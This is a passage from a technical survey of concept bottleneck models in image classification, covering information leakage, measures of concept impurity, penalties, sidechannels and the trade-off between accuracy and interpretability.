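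The models differed when Koh and colleagues corrected the concepts by hand. Replacing two of the ten x-ray concepts with their true values reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independent model did best because its rule was trained on true values. A joint model with a very small $\lambda$ got slightly worse when given the true values. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) also found that corrections generally help independent models most, and that they increased the errors of sequential and joint models on SkinCon, a collection of skin images.

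Independent training has its own problem, which *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) calls a train-test mismatch. The rule learns from clean labels but receives the encoder's noisy predictions when the model is in use.

### Where the labels come from

Human labels are expensive and contain errors. For CUB, Koh and colleagues gave every image of a species the same labels, which removes some of this noise but adds other errors. For example, a goldfinch whose forehead is hidden behind a leaf is still labelled as having a red forehead.

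Vision-language models such as CLIP provide scores without any labelling. They convert an image and a phrase $t_i$ into vectors of the same length, and the dot product serves as the concept's activation:

$$h_i(x) = e_{\text{image}}(x)\cdot e_{\text{text}}(t_i).$$

A language model can write the phrases, as GPT-3 did for the label-free models of Oikarinen and colleagues. This adds two sources of error. The language model lists the usual features of a goldfinch, for example, which may not be visible in a given photograph. An image can also resemble a phrase without showing the property it describes. Such errors can even benefit a classifier. Panousis and Marcos found that models often reach high accuracy by using concepts that help distinguish the classes but are absent from the image.

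The usual measure of concept accuracy can hide such errors. If 30 of 300 attributes are present in a photograph, a model that marks all 300 absent is 90% accurate. Panousis and Marcos therefore count how many of the attributes marked as present are correct. They also point out that the problem is older than CLIP. Earlier attribute classifiers for recognising animals could score well even on non-visual traits by relying on context that tends to accompany those traits.

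*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) notes that cheap labels are also unavailable for many specialised tasks, because they require concepts that people can put into words and a large model with prior knowledge of the field.

### Concept whitening

Concept whitening combines grounding with non-overlap. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, insert a module into a network that transforms one layer's features $z$ in two steps. The first step subtracts the mean $\mu$ and multiplies by a matrix $W$ that makes the features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance:

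$$\psi(z) = W(z - \mu), \qquad W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. Any rotation of the result is still uncorrelated, so non-overlap alone cannot determine which axes to use. The second step uses labels to choose the rotation. For each concept $j$ there is a set $X_j$ of $n_j$ example images, and training looks for perpendicular axes $q_j$ along which those examples score highly:

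$$\max_{Q}\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x\in X_j} q_j^\top \psi\big(z(x)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q^\top Q = I.$$

Training alternates between the classification loss and this objective, updating the rotation once every 20 batches. The concept examples can come from a different dataset. Chen and colleagues classified scenes but took their examples of concepts, such as "bed" and "person", from cropped photographs of objects.

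With three concepts, the module changed the accuracy of four standard networks by less than one percentage point. In a test with seven concepts, images of different concepts were 0.35 times as similar to each other as images of the same concept, compared with 0.94 times in an ordinary network.

An axis can still represent less than its name implies. When Chen and colleagues put the module in an early layer, the top images for the "airplane" axis mostly showed a white or grey object on a blue background. The classifier also uses the layer's unnamed axes, so the named ones explain only part of a prediction. And since the axes must be uncorrelated, those for concepts that occur together cannot all match their labels exactly.

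### How a score of 0.6 can name the species

Suppose a model with a single concept, "red forehead", has to distinguish photographs of European goldfinches from an equal number of photographs of redpolls, another finch with a red forehead.

1. Every bird has the label "present", so the label contains no information about the species. A rule that knows only the label is right half the time, and its task loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.
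2. Joint training can teach the encoder to give goldfinches a score of 0.9 and redpolls 0.6. Both scores are above 0.5 and count as "present", so concept accuracy is 100%.
3. The rule learns to answer "goldfinch" above 0.75 and "redpoll" below it. It is now always right, and its task loss can fall almost to zero.
4. The average concept loss is $\tfrac12(-\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.6) \approx 0.31$, compared with 0.11 if every bird scored 0.9. The trick therefore costs $0.20\lambda$ and saves up to 0.69, which makes it worthwhile for any $\lambda$ below about 3.4.

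Raising $\lambda$ narrows the gap but does not close it. A rule with large enough weights separates the species just as well using scores of 0.99 and 0.98, which raise the concept loss by only 0.005.

A user who sees "red forehead: 0.6" will probably think the forehead was hard for the model to detect. If the user confirms that the redpoll's forehead is red and corrects the score to 1, this accurate correction changes the model's prediction from "redpoll", which was right, to "goldfinch".

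Espinosa Zarlenga defines two kinds of leakage using mutual information, $I(a;b)$, which measures how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. Task leakage occurs when $I(h_i; y) > I(c_i; y)$, meaning that an activation carries more information about the answer than its label does. In the example, the label carries 0 bits about the species and the score carries 1 bit. Inter-concept leakage occurs when $I(h_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j)$, for example if the score for "red forehead" also indicates whether the bill is long.

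### The demonstrations of 2021

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee x-ray models with only one of the ten concepts. For the tenth concept, a rule that used its true label had an error of 0.80, the independent model 0.79 and the sequential model 0.75. The joint model's error was only 0.44, almost as low as its error with all ten concepts (0.42), so its single concept score carried most of the information the network had extracted about the knee.

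Margeloiu and colleagues also made heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each concept in the bird models. "Wing pattern" depended on the whole bird and "leg color" did not depend on the leg, even in independently trained models. They caution that heatmaps may be unsuitable for studying these models. The species-level labels could also explain the results, since a network can predict them by recognising the species.

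Leakage can occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed all fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained an encoder only to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both labels were always "absent", so they contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network used the encoder's two confidence scores to predict odd or even correctly for 69% of the digits, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores leaked this information because they reflect how far an input lies from the boundary of each concept, and some digits look more like a 4 than others do.

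Mahinpei and colleagues then tried two remedies. They gave a joint model an extra unlabelled activation, hoping it would absorb a missing third concept, but it did not do so consistently and the labelled activations stayed impure. They also tried concept whitening and could still predict each concept from the axes of the others. One reason is that uncorrelated quantities can depend on each other. If $a$ is equally often −1, 0 or 1 and $b = a^2$, their correlation is zero, although $a$ determines $b$. The other reason is that Chen and colleagues' purity tests summarise each concept's activations over the image in one number, whereas the classifier receives every activation.

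### Measuring leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, introduced the two most common measures. The oracle impurity score allows for the fact that real concepts are often related. A small network tries to predict the label of concept $j$ from the activation of concept $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is its AUC (the probability that it ranks a random example with concept $j$ above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing). $B_{ij}$ is the AUC of the same prediction from the true label of concept $i$. The score is

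$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\lVert A - B\rVert_F .$$

For two unrelated concepts, the off-diagonal entries of $B$ are 0.5. If each activation predicts its own concept perfectly and the other with an AUC of 0.9, the score is $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.57$.

The niche impurity score detects information spread over several activations. Computing it means leaving out the activations that correlate with a concept above a threshold, trying to predict the concept from the rest, and averaging the AUC over all concepts and thresholds.

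To test the measures, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues wrote artificial scores for five related concepts. In the pure version, "present" was a random number between 0.95 and 1. In the impure version, they divided this range into 16 slices, and the slice encoded the state of the other four concepts. "Absent" worked the same way between 0 and 0.05. From the pure version to the impure one, the oracle score rose from 4.7% to 22.6% and the niche score from 66.3% to 72.4%, while four older measures of disentanglement barely changed. But each concept's impure score contained complete information about all five concepts. If the small network had extracted all of it, the oracle score would have been about 75%, so a low oracle score does not prove that there is little leakage.

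Both measures compare concepts with each other, and they can miss information about the answer that no labelled concept covers. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that the measures also fail to detect when a concept depends on the wrong part of the input. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), models that leaked more tended to have lower niche scores.

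*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) uses a more direct test. It withholds the labels of some known properties during training, then estimates how much the activations reduce uncertainty about those properties beyond what the concept labels already reveal. This hidden-property score requires extra labels, so it suits research better than practice. Across models, its correlation with the oracle score ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 on the paper's five datasets, which supports the oracle score as a rough guide.

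### Rounding the scores and training the rule separately

The simplest remedy replaces each score with a yes or no:

$$\tilde h_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h_i \ge 0.5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The goldfinch's 0.9 and the redpoll's 0.6 both become 1, so the model can no longer distinguish them. Almudévar and colleagues show how much accuracy can depend on the lost information. On MPI3D, a collection of images of simple objects, they had models predict an object's shape from concepts that reveal little about it. An ordinary bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time, compared with 24.2% for a model that passed on only yes-or-no concepts.

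Rounding does not prevent all leakage. A jointly trained encoder could still mark the forehead "absent" for all redpolls, though this would lower its concept accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that even a fairly small number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, each defined by a random dividing line through the data, captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits.

With independent training, the score may still contain the extra information, but the rule was trained only on zeros and ones, so it never learned to associate 0.6 with "redpoll". Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only one of the three schemes that achieves the purpose of bottleneck models.

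### Penalising the extra information

Rounding limits what the rule receives, whereas an information bottleneck limits what the activations contain. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, add the mutual information between the input and the concepts to the loss. Apart from constants, one of their two versions is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{concept}} + \beta\, I(x; h), \qquad \beta = 0.5.$$

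The two prediction losses reward useful information and the last term penalizes all information, so the activations should keep only what helps predict the concepts or the answer. The other version replaces the explicit information term with a simpler one based on the entropy of the concepts.

The table gives results for the version above. "Hard" models round their concepts and "soft" models do not. AwA2 is a newer version of Animals with Attributes, and aPY contains photographs of objects with labelled attributes.

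| Model, without → with the penalty | CUB accuracy | AwA2 accuracy | aPY accuracy | Oracle impurity on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8% → 72.6% | 87.6% → 87.4% | 79.7% → 86.0% | 4.7% → 2.0% |
| Soft, independent | 63.9% → 64.6% | 85.2% → 85.3% | 79.2% → 84.8% | – |
| Hard, joint | 65.0% → 65.5% | 85.3% → 85.6% | – | 4.3% → 2.6% |
| Hard, independent | 64.4% → 69.1% | 83.6% → 83.4% | – | 3.8% → 3.7% |

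Accuracy rose on CUB and clearly on aPY, but hardly changed on AwA2. Corrections also worked better. The soft joint model's accuracy on CUB, averaged as simulated users corrected increasing numbers of concept groups, rose from 54.4% to 64.6%.

A penalty on information can improve both accuracy and purity because some of the extra information is irrelevant to the answer, such as the background of a photograph. A network can memorise chance links between backgrounds and species in the training data, and these links fail on new photographs. Koh and colleagues created an extreme case by giving each species its own type of background in training and then shuffling the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%. The rest of the extra information, like the difference between the goldfinch and the redpoll, is relevant to the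 answer but missing from the labels, so removing it must lower accuracy. The net effect depends on the strength of the penalty and on how completely the concepts determine the answer.

The results of Galliamov and colleagues do not establish that this is why their models improved. The hard independent model gained almost five percentage points on CUB while its impurity stayed about the same and its concept accuracy fell slightly. They estimate that plain bottleneck models retained less information about the input than the penalised ones, the opposite of what the penalty should achieve, and suggest that plain models discard useful information along with the rest. The small changes to the models required to add the penalty may also have contributed to the gains.

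One of the baselines also needs checking. The soft joint model's impurity scores without the penalty (4.69 ± 0.43 and 66.25 ± 2.31) exactly match those that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues published in 2023 for their pure artificial scores. This may be a copying error. Impurity also fell in the other jointly trained models, so the general finding does not depend on that row.

Almudévar and colleagues had published a similar penalty in 2025. They add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each activation and penalise any information about the input beyond the concept's label, $I(h_i; x \mid c_i)$. For yes-or-no concepts, this reduces to a squared distance from a fixed target:

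$$\frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_{i} \big(h_i(x) - m_i\big)^2, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} +3 & \text{if concept } i \text{ is present},\\ -3 & \text{if it is absent.}\end{cases}$$

On the log-odds scale normally used for such activations, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 are 2.2 and 0.4. Their squared distances from 3 are about 0.6 and 6.7, so the penalty pushes hardest on the redpoll's lower score and pulls both towards the same value. The noise obscures narrower gaps, such as the one between scores of 0.99 and 0.98, which differ by only 0.7 in log-odds, less than the typical size of the noise.

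| Data | Accuracy without penalty | Weak | Medium | Strong | Hidden-property score, none → strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 77.6% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% | 3.8% → 2.4% |
| AwA2 | 91.1% | 90.6% | 90.1% | 88.7% | 1.4% → 0.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.8% | 70.5% | 18.5% → 17.6% |
| Shapes3D | 100% | 100% | 32.2% | 30.1% | 18.1% → 0% |
| MPI3D | 99.9% | 92.7% | 46.0% | 24.9% | 28.1% → 0% |

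These experiments confirm that a penalty can reduce leakage, though only slightly on CIFAR10, and the scores for CUB are uncertain by about one percentage point. They do not confirm a general gain in accuracy, since accuracy rose only on CUB, at the weakest setting, and by about as much as it varies between runs. On Shapes3D, another collection of simple images, the weak penalty reduced the hidden-property score from 18.1% to 2.5% without lowering accuracy, so a small remaining leak was enough to reveal the answer.

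The experiments also support the distinction between the two kinds of information. On MPI3D and Shapes3D, even the weak penalty completely removed hidden properties that were irrelevant to the answer. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy at stronger settings is not a defect, because the concepts remained about as accurate as before and the model had only stopped using information missing from its explanation.

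### When the concept list is incomplete

Missing concepts increase leakage by more than these penalties reduce it. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the most predictive half of the CUB concepts, the oracle impurity of the soft joint model was 16.3% without the penalty and 13.2% with it.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is therefore necessary. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, an independently trained model classified 47.6% of the birds correctly. No penalty can recover the missing information, and few people would use such a model. The alternative is to keep the extra information away from the named scores. A hybrid model has 500 unnamed activations beside the 22 concepts, and an additional loss measures its error after all the named scores have been replaced by the true labels $c$:

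$$L_{\text{int}} = L_{\text{task}}\big(g(c,\, r(x)),\, y\big),$$

where $r(x)$ stands for the unnamed activations. The rule must learn what the true labels mean, and the unnamed activations must supply whatever the labels lack. In the finch example, the forehead score could be 1 for both species while an unnamed activation distinguished them, so correcting the forehead would no longer change the answer.

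The hybrid model classified 73.3% of the birds correctly, and its named concepts were about as accurate as the independent model's. Corrections improved its predictions but not those of the same model without the additional loss. On average, 4.3 of each species' five largest weights belonged to the same concepts as in the independent model, compared with 4.5 between two independent models with different random starting values.

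Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that leakage does not necessarily make a model less interpretable by the usual measures. However, those measures mainly test whether the model uses the named concepts properly, and many small weights on the 500 unnamed activations can add up. The hybrid model's advantage of almost 26 percentage points must come largely from information outside the 22 concepts, and a user cannot tell from the explanation what that information is.

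## What the penalties cost in accuracy

The hybrid bird model gained almost 26 percentage points from information that its explanation leaves out. Whether that gain justifies a less complete explanation depends on what was lost by restricting the model in the first place. The phrase "accuracy–interpretability trade-off" covers at least three different trade-offs. A model can lose accuracy because it is limited to a few concepts, or because the concepts it reports must be present in the input. An explanation can also become easier to read but less faithful to the model, even if the model's accuracy doesn't change.

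### The cost of using fewer concepts

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, measured the first cost on ImageNet. They started from B-cos networks, image classifiers in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that itself depends on the input. For any one image, a chain of such layers amounts to a single matrix. At one layer they inserted a sparse autoencoder and passed only its reconstruction on to the rest of the network. The score for class $c$ is then

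$$F_c(x) = \sum_k \sum_p w^c_{p,k}(x)\, h_{p,k}(x),$$

where $h_{p,k}$ is the activation of concept $k$ at position $p$ in the image and $w^c_{p,k}$ is the weight it receives from the later layers. The explanation is faithful by construction, because this sum is the model's prediction. Accuracy suffers only from what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

The autoencoders had 8,192 or 16,384 concepts and usually kept the 8, 16 or 32 strongest at each position. Accuracy rose with the number of concepts active per image, and early layers needed more active concepts than late layers to reach the same accuracy. In the fourth of ten blocks of a vision transformer, even 32 per position gave low accuracy, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tried 64. In their main comparison, the models lost less than 3% accuracy on ImageNet and less than 1% on CUB, compared with the same B-cos networks without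 autoencoders.

These accuracy losses are small, but the restriction is also mild. The limit applies to each position separately, so with 16 concepts at each of 49 positions, one image could activate up to 784. The study with online workers recommended at most 32. Far fewer concepts supply 80% of the positive contributions to a class score, so readers can shorten the list, but the shortened list no longer adds up to the prediction. Some entries also carry no information about the image. A few concepts were active in every image, probably because they encode the average of the layer's features. Deleting them from an early layer sharply reduced accuracy.

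*Concepts from Representations* (2026) varies the size of the whole concept set instead. Averaged over CIFAR10, CUB and CIFAR100 (small photographs in 100 categories), accuracy was reasonable with 50 concepts and almost stopped rising at 300. The number of concepts needed did not depend on the number of classes. Shrinking the set therefore seems to reduce accuracy mainly when the set is already small, which is also when explanations become short enough for people to check.

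### The cost of requiring correct concepts

Panousis and Marcos wanted to expose models that stay accurate by reporting attributes the photograph does not show. Their score, Clarity, is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{S} + \dfrac{1}{P} + \dfrac{1}{A}}.$$

Sparsity $S$ is the share of concepts that are inactive in an image, precision $P$ is the share of active concepts that are present in the image, and $A$ is classification accuracy. The harmonic mean of the three is low whenever any of the values is low. With an accuracy of 0.83, a sparsity of 0.84 and a precision of 0.15, the ordinary average is 0.61 but the harmonic mean is 0.33.

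The study used CUB and SUN because people have labelled the attributes of each photograph in them, and without such labels nobody can compute precision. Panousis and Marcos combined two sources of concept scores (CLIP, or a predictor trained on the attribute labels) with the L1, L0 and Bernoulli gates described earlier. These are the CUB results with the larger of two versions of CLIP, at the threshold that gave each model its highest Clarity:

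| Concept scores | Gate | Accuracy | Active attributes per photograph | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | L1 | 68.8% | 8 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| CLIP | L0 | 83.2% | 51 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| CLIP | Bernoulli | 76.4% | 14 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Trained on labels | L1 | 77.3% | 18 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Trained on labels | L0 | 80.0% | 49 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Trained on labels | Bernoulli | 77.5% | 11 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

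The most accurate model has the lowest precision. Its precision of 0.15 is barely better than chance, since a model that marked almost all 312 attributes as active scored 0.11. In one photograph of a cactus wren with 34 labelled attributes, an L0 model based on CLIP marked 27 attributes as active and got two right. A label-trained Bernoulli model marked 12 and got six right.

Panousis and Marcos conclude that models gain accuracy from the freedom to use concepts incorrectly. However, the most accurate model (83.2%) uses 51 attributes and the clearest one (77.5%) uses 11, and this difference explains much of the accuracy gap. The label-trained model is only 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the CLIP-based one when both use about 50 attributes, and it is 1.1 points more accurate when they use 11 to 14. On SUN, with about 20 active attributes each, a label-trained model reached 59.7%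 accuracy with a precision of 0.27, and a CLIP-based one reached 60.2% with a precision of 0.15. In these comparisons, models that used a similar number of attributes lost little or no accuracy when more of those attributes were correct.

Another comparison does show a substantial loss of precision in the reported attributes. A label-trained model without gates can report every attribute whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, it reported about ten attributes per photograph with a precision of 0.77, but it classified only 46.9% of the birds correctly. The gated Bernoulli model reported about as many attributes with a precision of 0.54 and classified 77.5% of the birds correctly. The gates favour attributes that separate species, which are probably harder to detect than those most birds share.

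Clarity hardly changes with the length of an explanation. Going from 11 active attributes to 51 makes the list almost five times as long, but sparsity falls only from 0.97 to 0.84 because the other 261 attributes are still inactive.

### Eight models and a question about trust

To validate Clarity, Panousis and Marcos used their study of 50 people who judged models by their active concepts. Participants gave ratings from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"), and each model's trust score was its average rating. Trust scores had a correlation of 0.97 with Clarity and 0.94 with precision alone.

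These correlations are based on only eight models. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.97 across eight points is compatible with a true value from about 0.86 to almost 1. Precision's 0.94 is well inside this range, so the data are not enough to show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision. A regression in which sparsity added nothing once Clarity was included is also based on these eight points.

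The models also form two clusters. Those trained on attribute labels averaged 0.79 for trust and 0.56 for Clarity, while those based on CLIP averaged −0.03 and 0.25. Any measure that separates these groups will correlate strongly with trust, even if it cannot rank the models within a group.

Trust is also a doubtful target. Participants had to say whether the model's answer was correct, so ideal ratings would follow accuracy. Across the eight models, however, the correlation between trust and accuracy was −0.47. With so few models that could be chance, but there is no sign that people trusted the more accurate models more. A plausible list of attributes may raise confidence in right and wrong answers alike. If a model gets 80 of 100 photographs right, a useful explanation would lead people to rate the 20 errors lower, and an average over all 100 would not show whether they did.

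### Sidechannels

A designer who cannot accept the loss of accuracy can add a sidechannel, an unnamed path from the input to the prediction beside the concepts. The 500 unnamed activations of the hybrid bird model are one example. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, write such models in a common form and measure how much the predictions depend on the unnamed path. With $c$ for the concepts and $z$ for the sidechannel, each model can predict in two modes:

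$$\text{default:}\quad p(y\mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c\mid x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid c,z),$$

$$\text{bottleneck:}\quad \bar p(y\mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c\mid x)\,p(z)\,p(y\mid c,z).$$

In default mode, the sidechannel's value depends on the image. In bottleneck mode, it comes from a fixed distribution, such as the average over the training images, so only the concepts carry information about the image at hand. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which both modes give the same answer:

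$$\text{SIS} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{y_x = \bar y_x\}\big].$$

If replacing the sidechannel changes the answer for 400 of 1,000 photographs, the score is 60%. Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for this case, but Hoeffding's inequality, which they cite, gives about 56% to 64%.

The score counts agreements, so it jumps when an answer flips and provides no useful slope for training. The penalty therefore compares the two modes' probabilities:

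$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{concept}} + \beta\, D\big(p(y\mid x),\, \bar p(y\mid x)\big),$$

where $D$ is a measure of the difference between two distributions. Raising $\beta$ makes the model rely less on the sidechannel.

A model may need its sidechannel even when the concepts fully determine the answer. Suppose the answer is the XOR of two concepts ("yes" when exactly one is present) and the rule is linear, with the score $w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + b$. The scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1) must both be positive, so their sum, $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$, must be positive. The scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) must both be negative, but they have the same sum, so no choice of weights works. A sidechannel solves this by supplying two extra activations, "first without second" and "second without first", which the linear rule only has to add. The rule still looks simple, but a neural network outside the explanation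 computes the XOR.

Debot and Marra tested several models on two tasks. On CelebA, the models predicted whether a person was labelled male, young or attractive, using other facial attributes as concepts, which do not determine these labels. On MNIST-Addition, the models predicted the sum of two handwritten digits. The concepts identify the digits, so they contain all the information needed.

Models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on their sidechannels, even on MNIST-Addition when the rule was a neural network that could have computed the sum from the concepts. With the penalty, models with neural network rules reached high accuracy without the sidechannel. Linear models were either very accurate and fully dependent on the sidechannel, or independent of it and very inaccurate.

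The linear models failed for the reason shown in the XOR example. Each possible sum has its own yes-or-no output, and the output for "the sum is 1" must be positive for 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 but negative for 0 + 0 and 1 + 1. A linear rule that chose the highest-scoring sum instead could solve the task without a sidechannel. If $t$ is the true total, the score $st - s^2/2$ is linear in the digit concepts for each candidate sum $s$, and it is highest at $s = t$. CMR, a model that learns logical rules, also failed at first. When Debot and Marra supplied it with rules from a decision tree, it became almost perfectly accurate and almost independent of its sidechannel.

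On CelebA, the penalty could reduce dependence on the sidechannel up to a point with little loss of accuracy. The most accurate linear model trained with the penalty reached 84.75%, compared with 84.94% for the best one without it. For the label "young", the unpenalised model gave several of its largest weights to unnamed activations, while the penalised model gave its largest weights to concepts such as gray hair. The penalty also made corrections to the concepts more effective. Two methods that encourage the use of concepts without penalising the sidechannel, one of which switches it off at random during training, improved the score less.

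A model can have a high SIS even when the concepts don't determine its predictions. If a model outputs "no" for 90% of photographs in default mode and for all of them in bottleneck mode, its score is 90%, although its bottleneck outputs don't depend on the concepts. The score is therefore most informative when reported with the accuracy of the bottleneck mode.

### Readability against faithfulness

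Post-hoc explanations leave the network unchanged, so its accuracy cannot fall, but simplifying an explanation can make it a worse description of the network. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines this with a loss of the form $\lambda_1 L_{\text{mimic}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{align}}$. The first term rewards imitation of the network, and the second rewards agreement with human concept labels. Each explanation is a weighted sum of 16 or 32 concepts.

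The experiments varied the requirements for faithfulness and readability. For faithfulness, the explanation had to match either all of the network's class scores or only its predicted class. For readability, the concepts were true yes-or-no labels, predicted probabilities or unrestricted numbers. The readability of these formats is assumed, since nobody tested the explanations on people.

The networks classified scenes into 2, 16 or 365 types. When the explanations had to match all the scores, unrestricted numbers came closest, with average distances from the network's output of 0.93, 1.26 and 2.20, compared with 4.20, 2.95 and 4.12 for yes-or-no concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that more readable explanations are less faithful, but the pattern is not consistent. On the two-type network, probabilities did worse (6.79) than yes-or-no concepts (4.20), and when the explanation had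 to match only the predicted class, unrestricted numbers did worst, at 15.08 against 7.13 for yes-or-no concepts.

The stronger finding is that the content of an explanation depends heavily on the settings. With yes-or-no concepts, the three concepts with the largest weights for "bedroom", positive or negative, were bed, building and pillow when the explanation had to match all scores, and cap, buffet and saucepan when it had to match only the predicted class. Across pairs of settings, the median overlap between the ten most important concepts was one for the networks with 16 and 365 types and two for the network with two. Some of this disagreement arises because Ramaswamy and colleagues removed correlated concepts separately for each format, which left each format with a different vocabulary. The two bedroom explanations, however, use the same format. Someone who reads only one of them cannot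 tell that another reasonable objective would have produced a different list.

Measuring faithfulness raises difficulties of its own. The small network in the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, for instance, can make up for what the explanation lacks. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, allow only the arithmetic a reader could do. For each class $i$, they multiply every concept's activation $a_{i,k}$ by its stated importance $\alpha_{i,k}$ and add the products:

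$$\hat F_i(x) = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, a_{i,k}(x).$$

They then compare the result with the network's output for all classes, both as raw scores and as probabilities. The probability error is $\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|$, which ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a network gives probabilities of 0.6 for goldfinch, 0.3 for siskin and 0.1 for sparrow, and the explanation gives 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. Both rank goldfinch first, but the error is 0.35 because the explanation gives goldfinch a much higher probability than the network does.

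Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures by replacing parts of a perfect explanation with random numbers. Their own measure, probability error, rose from 0 to 0.862 when the importances were random and to 0.883 when the concept directions were random too. A measure based on the method of Yeh and colleagues failed badly. In one version, its predictions matched the network's on only 9.0% of images with the perfect explanation, but on 97.6% with the fully random one. The measure that accompanies ICE doesn't use importances, so the explanation with random importances still got a perfect score.

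They then tested seven methods, with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into about 100 object categories:

| Method | Same predicted class | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO (directions from a singular value decomposition) | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CRAFT (factorises features into non-negative parts) | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
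| MCD (several directions per concept) | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD (MCD with image segmentation) | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |

Several methods almost always choose the same class as the network but get the probabilities of the other classes wrong. Kumar and Ahuja attribute this partly to concepts learned from one class's images alone, which describe images of other classes poorly. The errors matter when explaining why the network scored goldfinch above siskin, since the explanation depends on both scores.

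The test is strict for methods whose importances were never meant as weights, such as CRAFT, which derives them from a sensitivity analysis. A large error means that the displayed numbers do not add up to the prediction, but the directions could still be ones that the network uses. As concepts were added, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. Both need a leftover component that the explanation cannot show, much like a sidechannel.

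A perfect score also doesn't mean that an explanation is good. In the random-number check, the explanation that scored perfectly was the classifier's own last layer, which for the goldfinch photograph would again give only the line "goldfinch: 8.0".

### Whether the cost is unavoidable

A restriction can never improve the best possible fit to the training data, because an unrestricted network could learn the same function. It can still improve accuracy on new data. BotCL, for instance, slightly outperformed an ordinary network on photographs. The dispute is about how much restrictions reduce accuracy in practice, and why.

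The clearest evidence for a real trade-off comes from concept lists that lack information needed for the task. For example, no rule can separate goldfinches from redpolls by "red forehead" alone. Leakage can hide this loss of accuracy, since an activation that predicts a concept may also encode other information, as Almudévar and colleagues point out. A sidechannel can also restore the accuracy, but it doesn't restore the explanation.

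Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute much of the accuracy gap to design. They propose an entropy-based measure of how well a concept set suits a dataset, so that designers can reject a poor set before training. They also narrow the gap through distillation, which trains the bottleneck model to imitate a separate linear classifier. In *Concepts from Representations*, selecting the concepts that best reconstruct the image features gave higher accuracy than random selection or clustering. Computing the activations through a sparse decomposition of the features also worked much better than using CLIP's similarity scores. *Q-SENN*'s gains from adjusting the network to its sparse layer and CMR's recovery with better rules also suggest that design affects the gap.

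The most favourable recent result comes from *AnyBottle* (2026), which selects a small set of concepts without human labels. It matched the accuracy of the unrestricted network it imitates on most of six datasets, came within two percentage points on two others, and exceeded it on a collection of flower photographs. On three of the datasets, it reached 90% of its full accuracy with 27 or fewer concepts. Its concepts were at least as consistent across images as those of competing methods. But one of the three datasets, Imagenette, has only ten classes, so ten concepts that copied the class scores would be enough to classify its images. Consistency would not rule out such copies, since images of the same class tend to look alike.

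Accuracy with no visible loss is generally weak evidence because, as Srivastava and colleagues showed, a large enough set of random concepts can achieve it too. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examines models that add a concept layer to an already trained network. When random directions replaced the learned concepts, accuracy approached that of the unrestricted classifier as the number of directions grew, and the learned concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random ones. De Santis and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models preserved accuracy with about half as many concepts as the network had features, even when the concepts were random words.

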